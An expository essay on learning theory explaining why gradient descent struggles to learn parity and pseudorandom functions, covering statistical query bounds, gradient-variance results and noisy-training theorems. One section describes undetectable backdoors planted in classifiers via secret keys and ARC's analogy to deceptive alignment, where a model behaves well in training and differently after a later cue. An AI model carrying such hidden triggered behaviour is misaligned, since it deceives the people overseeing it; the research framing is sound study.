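# Can Gradient Descent Learn Parities and Cryptographic Functions?

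## What parities are, and why a network can hold functions it cannot learn

A parity function takes a string of bits and outputs whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of positions is odd or even. Simple error checks in data transmission work this way. In learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, parities are the standard example of a function that a neural network can compute but training may never find. The learner gets random strings, each labeled with its parity on a secret subset of positions, and has to predict the parity of new strings on the same subset.

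Computing a parity takes only a small network. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give the textbook construction: one hidden layer of k + 1 units computes the parity of k chosen bits exactly, with weights of modest size. The units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which forms a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The trick is that a parity depends only on s, the count of ones in the subset. As s climbs through 0, 1, 2, 3, the output zigzags through 0, 1, 0, 1, and each ReLU can add one bend to a line. For three bits the formula is

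s − 2[s − 1]₊ + 2[s − 2]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise. That uses three units; the extra one supplies a constant when the outputs are plus and minus one.

Gradient descent may fail to learn a parity even when the network can express it. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network on the parity of a random subset of the d input bits. The network had 10d hidden ReLUs, more than it needs to express every parity on d bits. The accuracy it reached in a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and around d = 30 it still did no better than chance after what they considered a reasonable time.

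### Two notations, and why near misses are worthless

With bits written as 0 and 1, let z be the input string of length n, and let c be a string of the same length with a 1 at each position in the secret subset S and a 0 elsewhere. The parity is then c·z mod 2, the remainder when the sum of the selected bits is divided by two. The other notation replaces each bit zᵢ with xᵢ = (−1)^zᵢ, so 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. Adding bits mod 2 then becomes multiplying signs, and the parity is the product of the xᵢ over the positions in S. Both notations describe the same function, but the first is more convenient for algebra and the second for averages.

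Take n = 3 and compare the parity of positions 1 and 2 with the parity of positions 2 and 3.

| Input | Parity of {1, 2} | Parity of {2, 3} | Product in ±1 notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The two functions agree on four inputs and disagree on four, so the last column averages to zero. The same holds for any two different parities on any number of bits, provided every string is equally likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves this by multiplying the two parities together. A position in both subsets contributes its sign twice, which makes +1, so it drops out. This leaves a product over the positions in exactly one subset, and there is at least one such position because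 the subsets differ. Its sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the rest, so the product averages to zero.

Mathematicians call such functions orthogonal. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, and any two of them are orthogonal. This makes learning difficult because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. If the secret subset has twenty positions, a guess that gets nineteen right and misses one predicts labels with exactly 50% accuracy, the same as a guess that gets none right.

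### Solving for the subset

Parities are still easy to learn by other means. Each labelled string gives a linear equation in the unknown bits of c, and Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together to eliminate the unknowns one by one. The example below has n = 4 and five labelled strings.

| String | Label | Equation (mod 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | c₁ + c₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | c₂ + c₃ = 1 |
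| 0111 | 0 | c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | c₁ + c₃ = 0 |
| 1001 | 0 | c₁ + c₄ = 0 |

Adding the equations for 0110 and 0111 cancels c₂ and c₃ and leaves c₄ = 1. The equation for 1001 then gives c₁ = 1, the one for 1100 gives c₂ = 0, and the one for 0110 gives c₃ = 1. The secret subset is {1, 3, 4}.

The label of 1010 added no information, because 1010 is the sum of 1100 and 0110 and its label had to be the sum of theirs. Random strings are sometimes redundant in this way, so the learner needs slightly more than n of them. By the orthogonality above, a wrong subset gives the right label on half of all strings, so it matches all m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them matches every example is below 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With n + 10 examples, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

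Elimination also takes little computation. It removes n unknowns in turn, each removal takes around n row additions, and each addition touches up to n bits, so the total grows as n³. At n = 30, about where the network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues got stuck, that is some tens of thousands of single-bit additions, whereas trying every subset would mean checking more than a billion.

A single wrong label can ruin this method's answer. Suppose the label of 0111 arrives as 1 instead of 0. Adding its equation to the one for 0110 now gives c₄ = 0, and the rest follows, with c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0. The answer is the subset {2}. The spare equation for 1010 still holds, so it doesn't reveal the error. But the parity of position 2 matches the true parity on only half of all strings, so one wrong label in five has made a perfect predictor no better than guessing. With more examples, a contradiction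 would eventually appear, but it would not show which label was wrong.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, then the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ. If each label has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, a sum of twenty labels beats a coin toss by only about one in two million. Elimination on a long string adds many labels to recover each bit, so its output is almost random. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can recover a general hidden parity when a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, a problem called learning parity with noise.

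### What training does instead

A neural network is a formula with a large set of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. To train one, a programmer picks a loss: a number that measures how far the network's output on an example is from the correct label. Half the squared difference is a common choice. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased a little. A training step moves every weight a short way against its entry,

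w ← w − γ∇L(w)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and γ the step size. Then the computation starts again from the new weights. Nothing in the procedure looks for equations or adds examples together mod 2. It goes downhill on the loss, and it works only if the slope has something to do with the target.

For parities, it matters which examples go into L. A full-batch step averages the loss over all the data. Theorists usually idealise this to the whole distribution of possible examples, which for parities means all 2ⁿ strings, and call the resulting gradient the population gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one random labelled example per step, or the average over b fresh examples in its mini-batch form. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, found that for parities SGD is more than a substitute for the full average, though in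 practice people treat it as a slightly noisy one that needs less computation. Elimination uses exact relations between individual strings. Averaging over many strings loses those relations, and approximate averages provably contain almost no information about a hidden parity. A step on a single example still contains that example, and a network could in principle use it.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if some algorithm, using a number of steps and examples that grow at most polynomially with n, predicts the labels of new examples better than chance by a fixed margin. The target is a random member of the class, and the algorithm does not know which. Under this definition, 51% accuracy at every n is enough. Abbe and Sandon chose this low standard for their negative results because a method that fails to meet it also fails any stricter one. Other work, including that of Blum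 and colleagues, requires the algorithm to reach any accuracy the user specifies. Parities with correct labels are efficiently learnable by both standards, because elimination recovers the subset exactly. Both standards require only that some algorithm succeed, which leaves open whether gradient-based training does.

### Representing, determining, finding

"Can a network learn this function?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

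- Can the network represent the function, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it?
- Do the examples determine the function, so that a learner with unlimited computing time could single it out?
- Can a given training method find suitable weights in a reasonable number of steps?

A network with k + 1 hidden units can represent a parity on k of n bits, and about n + 10 random examples almost always determine the subset. The difficulty is entirely in finding that subset. A wider or deeper network is therefore not an obvious fix, since the network with 10d units in the experiment already had more than it needed to represent the parity.

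Other functions, like parities, are seldom hard for a network to represent. Abbe and Sandon recall a classical result that a network of size about T² can compute any yes-or-no function of bits that a computer can evaluate in time T. Anyone who knows the function can set the starting weights to compute it, leaving nothing to learn, so a claim that training fails has to exclude this. One way is to draw the target at random after the starting weights are set. Another is to fix the target and require random starting weights of an ordinary kind. These approaches lead to different theorems, and neither kind automatically implies the other. Shoshani and Shamir wrote their paper because the classical bounds did not explain why standard training should also fail on a fixed, known parity, such as the one over all n bits.

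### Secret keys and hidden behaviour

The secret subset of a parity is like a simple cryptographic key, a short string that lets whoever has it compute the function easily. It is not secure, because elimination recovers it from a few more than n correct labels. Cryptography provides functions for which no comparable method works. Anyone with the key to a pseudorandom function can evaluate it quickly, but an observer without the key, as the survey *Pseudorandom Functions* defines the term, cannot efficiently tell the function from a completely random one, even after choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. A network of moderate size can represent such a function. Enough examples determine the function up to a small error, since a learner with unlimited time could try every key, but no efficient method can find it, including gradient descent. The lecture slides of MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026)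 state more generally that no efficient algorithm learns a class that contains pseudorandom functions, whatever form its answer takes.

Keys also make it possible to hide behaviour inside a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns a model that tests well and keeps a backdoor key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by altering a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. A black-box guarantee covers tests that only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a much stronger white-box guarantee also covers tests that inspect every weight. Either way, the altered model must be about as accurate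 as the honest one, or comparing their accuracy would tell them apart. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) lists a further property, non-replicability, which means that nobody without the key can efficiently produce an input that sets off the backdoor.

In the bank example, somebody generates the key and builds the model around it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI safety, has considered the case where nobody does this. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by ARC, treats the training process itself as the adversary. It concerns models that might behave well in training and differently once some later cue appears. ARC thinks it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor, though it finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible. ARC offers this as a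 judgement, without proof. The evidence on parities gives some reason to share it, since gradient descent struggles to find even a key that elimination recovers in a fraction of a second. But failing to find a key that somebody else chose does not show that training can never produce a key of its own. An undetectable backdoor needs structure in the network that is tied to a secret key. Could gradient-based training produce such structure when nobody has planted it, starting from honestly random weights and using data that nobody has rigged?

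## Statistical queries: learning from averages, and why parities defeat it

Gradient descent on a full average is one of a family of learning methods that use labelled examples only to estimate averages. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, defined this family and proved that no efficient method in it can learn parities. The proof is short and doesn't involve neural networks.

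### The query and its tolerance

In Kearns's model the learner never sees an example. It sends requests to an oracle, which is the theorists' word for a black box that returns answers. Each request consists of a tolerance τ and a function q, which takes an input x and a label y and gives a number between −1 and 1. If the hidden target is f, the oracle may return any value v that satisfies

|v − E[q(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ

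where E is the average over random inputs. A request of this kind is a statistical query (SQ).

Kearns's queries took only the values 0 and 1, so each answer estimated the probability of some event, for instance that bit 3 equals the label. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) lets q take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the same guarantee. The choice affects only constants in the results below.

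A learner is efficient in this model if the number of queries, the time needed to evaluate each q, and 1/τ all grow at most polynomially with n. The condition on τ is needed because imitating the oracle with real examples means averaging q over a sample, and the sample size has to grow as 1/τ². Estimating a single answer to within τ = 0.001 with 99% confidence takes several million examples.

Parities would be easy to learn if the tolerance were zero. Let q be 1 when x is the string 1000…0 and its label is odd, and 0 otherwise. The exact average is 2⁻ⁿ if position 1 belongs to the secret subset and zero if it doesn't, so n such queries, one per position, would reveal the whole subset. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) remark in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* that exact answers would be at least as useful as looking up the label of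 any input. With a tolerance of 0.001, this method stops working at around n = 10, because 2⁻ⁿ is then smaller than the error the oracle is allowed.

### Why averages survive wrong labels

Kearns wanted learning algorithms that still work when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that noise flips each label with probability η, independently and with η below one half. To see what this does to a query, write labels as +1 and −1 and split q into two parts:

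q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x)

Here a(x) is half the sum of q(x, +1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The first part ignores the label, and the second multiplies the label by some function of the input. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey of the field, credits this split to Bshouty and Feldman. With clean labels the average of q is

E[a(x)] + E[b(x)f(x)]

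and with noisy ones it is

E[a(x)] + (1 − 2η)·E[b(x)f(x)]

So noise shrinks the second term by a known factor, and a learner can correct for this. It estimates the first term from the inputs alone, subtracts it, and divides the remainder by 1 − 2η. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a correlation of 0.2 appears as 0.1, and the learner doubles it. This also doubles the sampling error, so the sample has to be four times as large to keep the same accuracy. If 45% of the labels are wrong, it has to be a hundred times as large, but its size is still polynomial. Kearns also covers the case where the learner doesn't know η. The learner then repeats the calculation for a series of guesses and keeps the result that agrees best with the noisy data.

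In Gaussian elimination, by contrast, the factor 1 − 2η compounds with every label that goes into a sum.

Many ordinary learning methods fit the statistical query model already or need only modest changes. To learn a rule that is the AND of some unknown input bits, a standard algorithm discards every bit that is 0 in some positive example, since that bit can't be part of the rule. A single wrong label can make it discard a bit that is part of the rule. Kearns's version estimates how often each bit is 0 among the positive examples and discards the bit only if that rate is clearly above zero. Linear classifiers can also be learned in this model, at least when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Two such classifiers then disagree in proportion to the angle between their weight vectors, so estimating the error rates of n trial classifiers is enough to locate the target. Blum, Furst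 and colleagues add ID3, a widely used method for growing decision trees. Shoshani and Shamir point out that gradient descent on the expected loss also fits the model, with the gradient of the loss on one example as the query function.

Kearns reported that almost every class known to be efficiently learnable from noise-free examples could also be learned from statistical queries, with the notable exception of parities.

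### Counting the parities that one query can exclude

Let the inputs be uniform over all 2ⁿ strings, and let χ_S be the parity on the subset S in ±1 notation. If the target is χ_S, the average of a query q is E[a] + E[bχ_S]. The learner can compute E[a] because it knows q and the input distribution, so all the information about S is in the second term, the correlation c_S between b and the hidden parity.

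The parities are orthogonal to one another and there are exactly as many of them as there are strings. It follows that every function on strings is a sum of parities with suitable coefficients, and for b the coefficients are the correlations c_S. Now square this sum and average it over all inputs. Products of two different parities average to zero, and the square of any parity is 1, which leaves

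Σ c_S² = E[b²] ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets. The equation is Parseval's identity. It is Pythagoras's theorem in 2ⁿ dimensions, with the parities as perpendicular axes.

For a small case, let n = 3 and let b be the majority vote of the three signs. One can check on all eight strings that

majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The four coefficients have squares of ¼ each, which add up to 1. Majority therefore correlates fairly well with four of the eight parities and not at all with the other four. Another choice of b could spread the total over all eight parities or put all of it on one, but no choice makes the total larger than 1.

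If M parities each have a correlation with b of size at least τ, the squares of those correlations add up to at least Mτ². This sum can't exceed 1, so M is at most 1/τ². At τ = ½ the limit is four parities, and the majority function on three bits reaches it.

Now suppose the oracle answers every query with E[a], the average if the labels were coin flips. This answer is within the tolerance for every parity whose correlation with b is at most τ. It falls outside the tolerance for at most 1/τ² parities, so each query rules out at most that many. Choosing later queries based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the learner could have predicted every answer before it started. After t queries, at least 2ⁿ − t/τ² parities are still consistent with all the answers.

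The learner must output a prediction rule h, and Parseval's identity limits h in the same way. If h predicts a parity with 51% accuracy, its correlation with that parity is 0.02, and h can have a correlation that large with at most 2,500 parities. So a learner that makes t queries reaches 51% accuracy on at most t/τ² + 2,500 of the 2ⁿ possible targets.

With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, each query excludes at most a million parities out of roughly 1.27 × 10³⁰. Excluding half of them would take more than 6 × 10²³ queries, or about 20 million years at a billion queries per second. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem with about 110 examples and about a million single-bit additions.

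Kearns's original proof shows the same thing by bounding a variance. He drew the parity at random and measured how much the true answer to a fixed query varies from one parity to the next. For queries with values 0 and 1, the variance is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. At n = 100, the standard deviation is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the true answer is almost the same whichever parity is the target.

Both proofs show that the learner fails on nearly all parities, but neither shows that any particular parity is hard.

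### SQ dimension, and parities on a few bits

Blum, Furst and colleagues generalized the argument using a measure called the SQ dimension. The SQ dimension of a class of functions is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value. They proved that if d is at least 16 and every tolerance is at least 1/d^(1/3), then a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to do even slightly better than guessing. Reyzin's survey uses 1/d instead of 1/d³ in the definition. For parities under uniform inputs, the dimension is 2ⁿ under either definition, because distinct parities have zero correlation.

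Functions that are only nearly orthogonal need a different proof, since Parseval's identity no longer applies as it stands. Reyzin gives a short one due to Szörényi (2009), in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*. Suppose b has a correlation of at least τ with each of M functions. Its correlation with their sum is then at least Mτ. But the sum is not very large, because nearly orthogonal functions mostly fail to reinforce each other: its mean square is at most M + M²/d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the correlation of two functions can't exceed the product of their sizes, then gives

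M²τ² ≤ M + M²/d

and so M is at most d/(dτ² − 1). When d is large this is close to the 1/τ² from before. Allowing for negative correlations doubles it, and the learner needs about (dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

A small dimension, on the other hand, makes a class at least weakly learnable. The learner takes a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and queries the target's correlation with each. At least one correlation must be noticeably nonzero, since otherwise the target could be added to the set, which was already as large as possible. That function, or its negation, predicts the target a little better than chance. This takes d queries, though their tolerance has to be as fine as 1/(3d³).

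A sparse parity depends on exactly k of the n bits. Any two different sparse parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so their statistical query dimension is at least the number of ways to choose k bits from n. With n = 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, each query can rule out at most 10,000 of these parities.

| Bits in the parity (k) | Number of parities | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
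| 3 | 19,600 | 2 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | about 210 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | about 1 million |
| 25 | about 126 trillion | about 13 billion |

For k = 3 the bound is weak. A learner can succeed by testing all 19,600 candidates, and a tolerance as crude as 0.4 is enough because the right candidate has correlation 1 and every other candidate has correlation 0. This method is efficient for any fixed k, since the number of candidates grows only as a power of n, but it stops being efficient when k grows with n. The count in the table peaks at k = 25 and then falls to a single parity at k = 50, where the bound is trivial.

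Even the parities on about log₂ n of the n input bits are too numerous for an efficient SQ algorithm to learn, and small decision trees and DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) can compute them. For example, a decision tree with 1,024 leaves can compute a parity of ten bits, using one leaf for each setting of those bits. With 1,024 input bits to choose from, there are about 3 × 10²³ such parities. Blum, Furst and colleagues concluded that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn polynomial-size decision trees or DNF formulas under uniform inputs, even weakly. This rules out ID3 and its relatives as a general solution for learning decision trees.

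### What elimination has that queries lack

Elimination still learns parities quickly because it works from individual labelled strings, which also means it is not an SQ algorithm. A query could single out one string, as in the example with zero tolerance, but a random input equals that string with probability only 2⁻ⁿ, so its label changes the average by far less than τ.

Kearns drew the contrast using the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. It determines roughly how many examples a learner needs with unlimited computing time. Parities on n bits have VC dimension n but SQ dimension 2ⁿ. About n examples therefore contain enough information to identify a parity, but averages over examples lose nearly all of that information.

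The proof also applies to learners with unlimited computing time, which would need just as many queries because the answers contain too little information. The result therefore needs no unproven assumption, unlike the claim that noisy parities are hard for every efficient algorithm. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman showed that learning from noisy labels does not require statistical queries. They found a class of parities on a short stretch of the input that an algorithm can learn efficiently from noisy examples but that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn.

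### When the errors are random

The oracle in the proof always returns the one value that carries no information, which the rules permit because the true value is within τ of it. The error in a real sample average is random, can go in either direction, and isn't chosen to hide the target. Shoshani and Shamir count the oracle's freedom to choose its error as one of the two main weaknesses of SQ bounds as an explanation of why training fails. Gradient descent uses the true average or an unbiased estimate of it, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as it stands.

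For parities, the oracle's distortion is tiny. Parseval's identity implies that the average of c_S² over all parities is at most 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 100, a typical correlation is therefore no bigger than about 10⁻¹⁵. The oracle typically has to shift its answer by only that much, although a shift of 10⁻³ is allowed. Random sampling error would usually hide such a small difference too. An average over m examples is off by around 1/√m, so detecting an effect of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 10³⁰ examples.

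Yang (2002), in *New Lower Bounds for Statistical Query Learning*, made this into a theorem by replacing the adversarial oracle with an honest one. The learner submits a function q with values +1 and −1 and a sample size m, and the oracle returns the actual average of q over m fresh labelled examples. Yang proved that a class of SQ dimension d still requires a running time of at least about d/log d, even for weak learning. His slightly different definition of the dimension requires all pairs of functions to have nearly the same correlation, a condition that parities meet exactly. In a later version stated by Reyzin, the queries must together use at least a constant times d examples, which for parities on 100 bits is again roughly 10³⁰.

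In the honest model, more accurate answers require more examples, so the learner can no longer get an exact answer from a query that uses few of them. The exponential bound still holds, as a rough calculation shows. Distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. Each example in the honest model acts as a toss of a coin whose bias depends on c_S, and the average of c_S² is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the learner needs around 2ⁿ tosses. The average is the same whether the learner aims its queries at one candidate parity or spreads them over many.

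The honest bound covers even samples of size one, where no averaging takes place. Elimination is still impossible there because it needs all n bits of a string together with its label, while the learner gets only a single bit about an example that it never sees and can't ask about again. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) likewise extends its lower bounds to an oracle that gives one bit per random sample. So the result for parities doesn't depend on the adversary. Abbe and Sandon also use random noise in their bounds for gradient descent.

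The limit of one bit per example, however, does not apply to training. A gradient has an entry for every weight, all computed from the same batch, and each entry is a real number that may have many digits. Averaging over a batch makes individual examples harder to recover, but not necessarily impossible. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning from mini-batch averages can do more than learning from statistical queries if the gradients are precise enough for the size of the batch.

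## How little a gradient says about a hidden parity

A gradient contains far more digits than a one-bit answer, but the digits help only if they change when the hidden parity changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put a number on that change. They fix a network and its weights w, draw the target h at random from a class H, and compute how much the population gradient ∇F_h(w) varies with h. F_h is the loss averaged over all inputs, with labels from h. The variance is

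Var = E‖∇F_h(w) − ḡ‖²

where ḡ is the average gradient over all targets in H, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the variance is close to zero, the gradient is almost the same vector for every target, and following it can't favour the right one.

### A bound on the variance

Suppose that the targets take the values +1 and −1 and that any two of them are uncorrelated. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output (its output, not its loss). The loss may be half the squared error. It may also be a function of the output times the label whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, such as the hinge loss, a common choice for classifiers. Then

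Var ≤ G²/|H|

where |H| is the number of targets.

The proof is easiest for half the squared error. Write p(x) for the network's output on input x and g(x) for the gradient of that output. One example contributes (p(x) − h(x))·g(x) to the gradient of the loss, so the population gradient is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)]

The first term is the same for every target. Each entry of the second term is the correlation between the target and one entry g_j of g. By Parseval's identity, or the corresponding inequality when H doesn't contain every parity, the squares of these correlations over all targets in H add up to at most E[g_j²]. The average squared correlation is therefore at most E[g_j²]/|H|, and summing over the entries gives a bound of G²/|H|. For the other losses, the gradient splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part multiplied by the label, just as a statistical query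 does, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Across all 2ⁿ parity targets, the standard deviation of the gradient is at most G·2^(−n/2). The last column of the table compares this with sampling error. An average over m examples typically differs from the population gradient by about G/√m, so m must reach about 2ⁿ before the error is as small as the differences between targets.

| Input bits (n) | Standard deviation, at most | Examples needed to match it |
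|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 G | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.001 G | about 1 million |
| 30 | 0.00003 G | about 1 billion |
| 46 | 0.0000001 G | about 70 trillion |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ G | about 10³⁰ |

Rounding becomes a problem at around n = 46. Single precision, a standard 32-bit number format, spaces numbers just above 1 about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding can erase the differences in a gradient whose fixed part has length around G. Sampling error hides these differences at much smaller n. At n = 30, the sampling error from a batch of 1,000 examples is already about a thousand times the standard deviation.

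Making the network wider or deeper changes the bound only through G. If each weight has a moderate effect on the output, G grows as the square root of the number of weights. Using a million times as many weights then multiplies G by a thousand, and twenty more input bits cancel the effect on the bound.

The variance is an average over targets, so at particular weights a few parities can still give gradients far from ḡ. For example, if a network already computes one parity, its gradient is very different when that parity is the target. But at n = 30, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the gradient differs from ḡ by more than G/1,000 for fewer than one parity in a thousand.

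The gradient varies more with the hidden parity when the parities are sparse, because there are fewer of them. For the 19,600 parities on three of 50 bits, the bound on the standard deviation is G/140, which is large enough to detect with a batch of some tens of thousands of examples. For parities on ten of 50 bits, the bound is about G/100,000.

The result also extends beyond bits. A parity in ±1 notation equals cos(π c·z), a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Shamir about targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a known periodic function and v is an unknown vector of length r. Such a target varies in parallel stripes, which get narrower as r grows. If the inputs come from a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian, the variance is exponentially small once both r and the number of inputs are moderately large.

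### Two experiments with parities, and one with pictures

The lack of progress at around n = 30 in the 2017 parity experiment fits the bound but doesn't test it directly, since the experiment measured accuracy and not the variance of the gradient.

A network can also fit its training examples without learning the parity. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, generated 13-by-13 pictures in which each square was black with probability one half, and labelled each picture by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures for up to 80 passes. It learned the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. The training set contained more than enough information to identify the parity, since Gaussian elimination would have needed only about 180 pictures.

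Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also found a task in which a parity of only three bits was too hard to learn. The network had to work out each bit from a 28 by 28 pixel picture of a straight line. A picture's label was +1 if the line sloped upward and −1 if it sloped downward. The input was k pictures, and the target was the product of their labels. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, gave each picture a score, and a second network like the one in the parity experiment combined the k scores.

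They trained this system in two ways. End-to-end training used only the loss on the final product, while the alternative added a loss on each picture's own label, so that the first network learned about slopes directly. With these intermediate labels, 2,500 steps gave a good solution for every k tested, up to 4. End-to-end training worked with one or two pictures but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 steps.

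The second network could easily combine three correct bits, but it was hard to get a useful signal to the first network. Suppose the first network's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the true slopes. Because the pictures are independent, the product of the scores has a correlation of 0.01 with the target for two pictures and 0.001 for three. A small improvement in the scores therefore hardly changes the loss until the scores are good. Intermediate labels avoid this because each improvement in a picture's score then lowers the loss separately.

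Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a related bound for an idealised version of the task, in which each picture is a list of D Gaussian numbers and its label is the sign of a hidden weighted sum. The variance is at most

G² · (C·√(k log D / D))ᵏ

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. When D is large, the bound shrinks much faster with each extra picture than the earlier one does with each extra bit.

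Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also measured the signal in the real system at the start of training. They multiplied the gradient of the output by the label, averaged this product over examples, and compared the squared length of the average with the product's variance across examples. For three or more pictures, the ratio was so small that sampling error and rounding could hide the signal completely. Gülçehre and Bengio had earlier run a similar experiment and blamed local minima, settings of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead attribute the failure to gradients that are noisy and contain too little information.

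### Why a tiny difference doesn't prove failure

With exact arithmetic, training could in principle magnify even a difference of 10⁻¹⁵. A huge step size would do this, as would starting part of the network at a maximum of the loss, where the slightest push determines the direction of every later step. The variance bound holds at one fixed setting of the weights, so by itself it doesn't rule out such amplification over many steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a formal proof of failure needs an oracle that returns each gradient with an arbitrary error, though the error can be far below machine precision.

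The bound also doesn't apply to gradients on single examples. Under half the squared error, switching the label of one example changes its gradient by 2g(x), which isn't small. Only averaging makes these contributions cancel. Abbe and Sandon point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Each gradient can reveal a label, and Gaussian elimination can then recover the parity from the labels.

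### What noise does to gradient descent

Abbe and Sandon's 2020 theorem covers a whole training run of T steps. Each step computes the gradient on each of m fresh examples, clips every entry to [−A, A], averages the results, and multiplies by the step size γ to get the update. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. The starting weights and the architecture can be anything that doesn't depend on the target.

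Two quantities enter the bound. Cross-predictability measures how much one function from the class reveals about another, on average. If F and F′ are independent draws from the class, it is

CP = E[(E_x[F(x)F′(x)])²]

where the inner average is over inputs and the outer one over the two functions. Two random parities are identical with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise uncorrelated, so their cross-predictability is 2⁻ⁿ. For parities on exactly k bits it is one divided by the number of ways to choose those bits. In a batch of m examples, even unrelated functions agree or disagree more than average by chance, which gives

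CP_m = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)·CP

SQ dimension can indicate that a class is hard to learn when cross-predictability does not. Abbe and Sandon take all the parities and add every function that matches the first input bit on all but n inputs. The parities make the SQ dimension at least 2ⁿ. But there are about 2^(n²) of the other functions, so a random draw almost always gives one of them, and the cross-predictability is close to 1. A learner that outputs the first bit succeeds on almost every target in this class, even though it fails on the parities.

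Junk flow, JF, measures how far training would move the weights if the labels were coin flips. It is the sum, over all steps, of the step size times the length of the average gradient on such labels. Abbe and Sandon's proof instead requires the root-mean-square length of the gradient on single examples, which can be larger. For example, if a network's output starts at zero and the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient on random labels is zero, but real labels can still move the weights. With |E| weights, both versions of the sum are at most γTA√|E|.

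The theorem is

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (1/σ) · JF · CP_m^(1/4)

The proof compares training on the real labels with training on random coin-flip labels. The coin flips contain no information about the target, so the second run ends with an accuracy of one half. At each step, the difference between the two runs' average gradients is small when cross-predictability is low. Because of the added noise, no test can distinguish the two updates with an advantage of more than about this difference divided by 2σ. The sum of these advantages over all steps limits how much better than chance the real run can do.

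For parities, Abbe and Sandon improve the exponent from 1/4 to 1/2, which greatly reduces the noise the bound requires. For example, if a network has 10,000 weights and trains for a million steps of size 0.01, with gradient entries of at most 1 and n = 100, the junk flow is at most a million. To guarantee an accuracy below 51%, the general bound requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3 on every weight at every step, which would ruin almost any training run. The parity version requires only about 10⁻⁷, comparable to the single-precision rounding of a weight near 1. However, rounding error isn't Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it.

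Their parity theorem makes the same point for large n. Training a network of polynomial size with full gradients fails to reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) under these conditions:

- fewer than 2^(n/10) steps
- a step size of at most 2^(n/10)
- gradient entries of at most 2^(n/10)
- noise with variance of at least 2^(−n/10)

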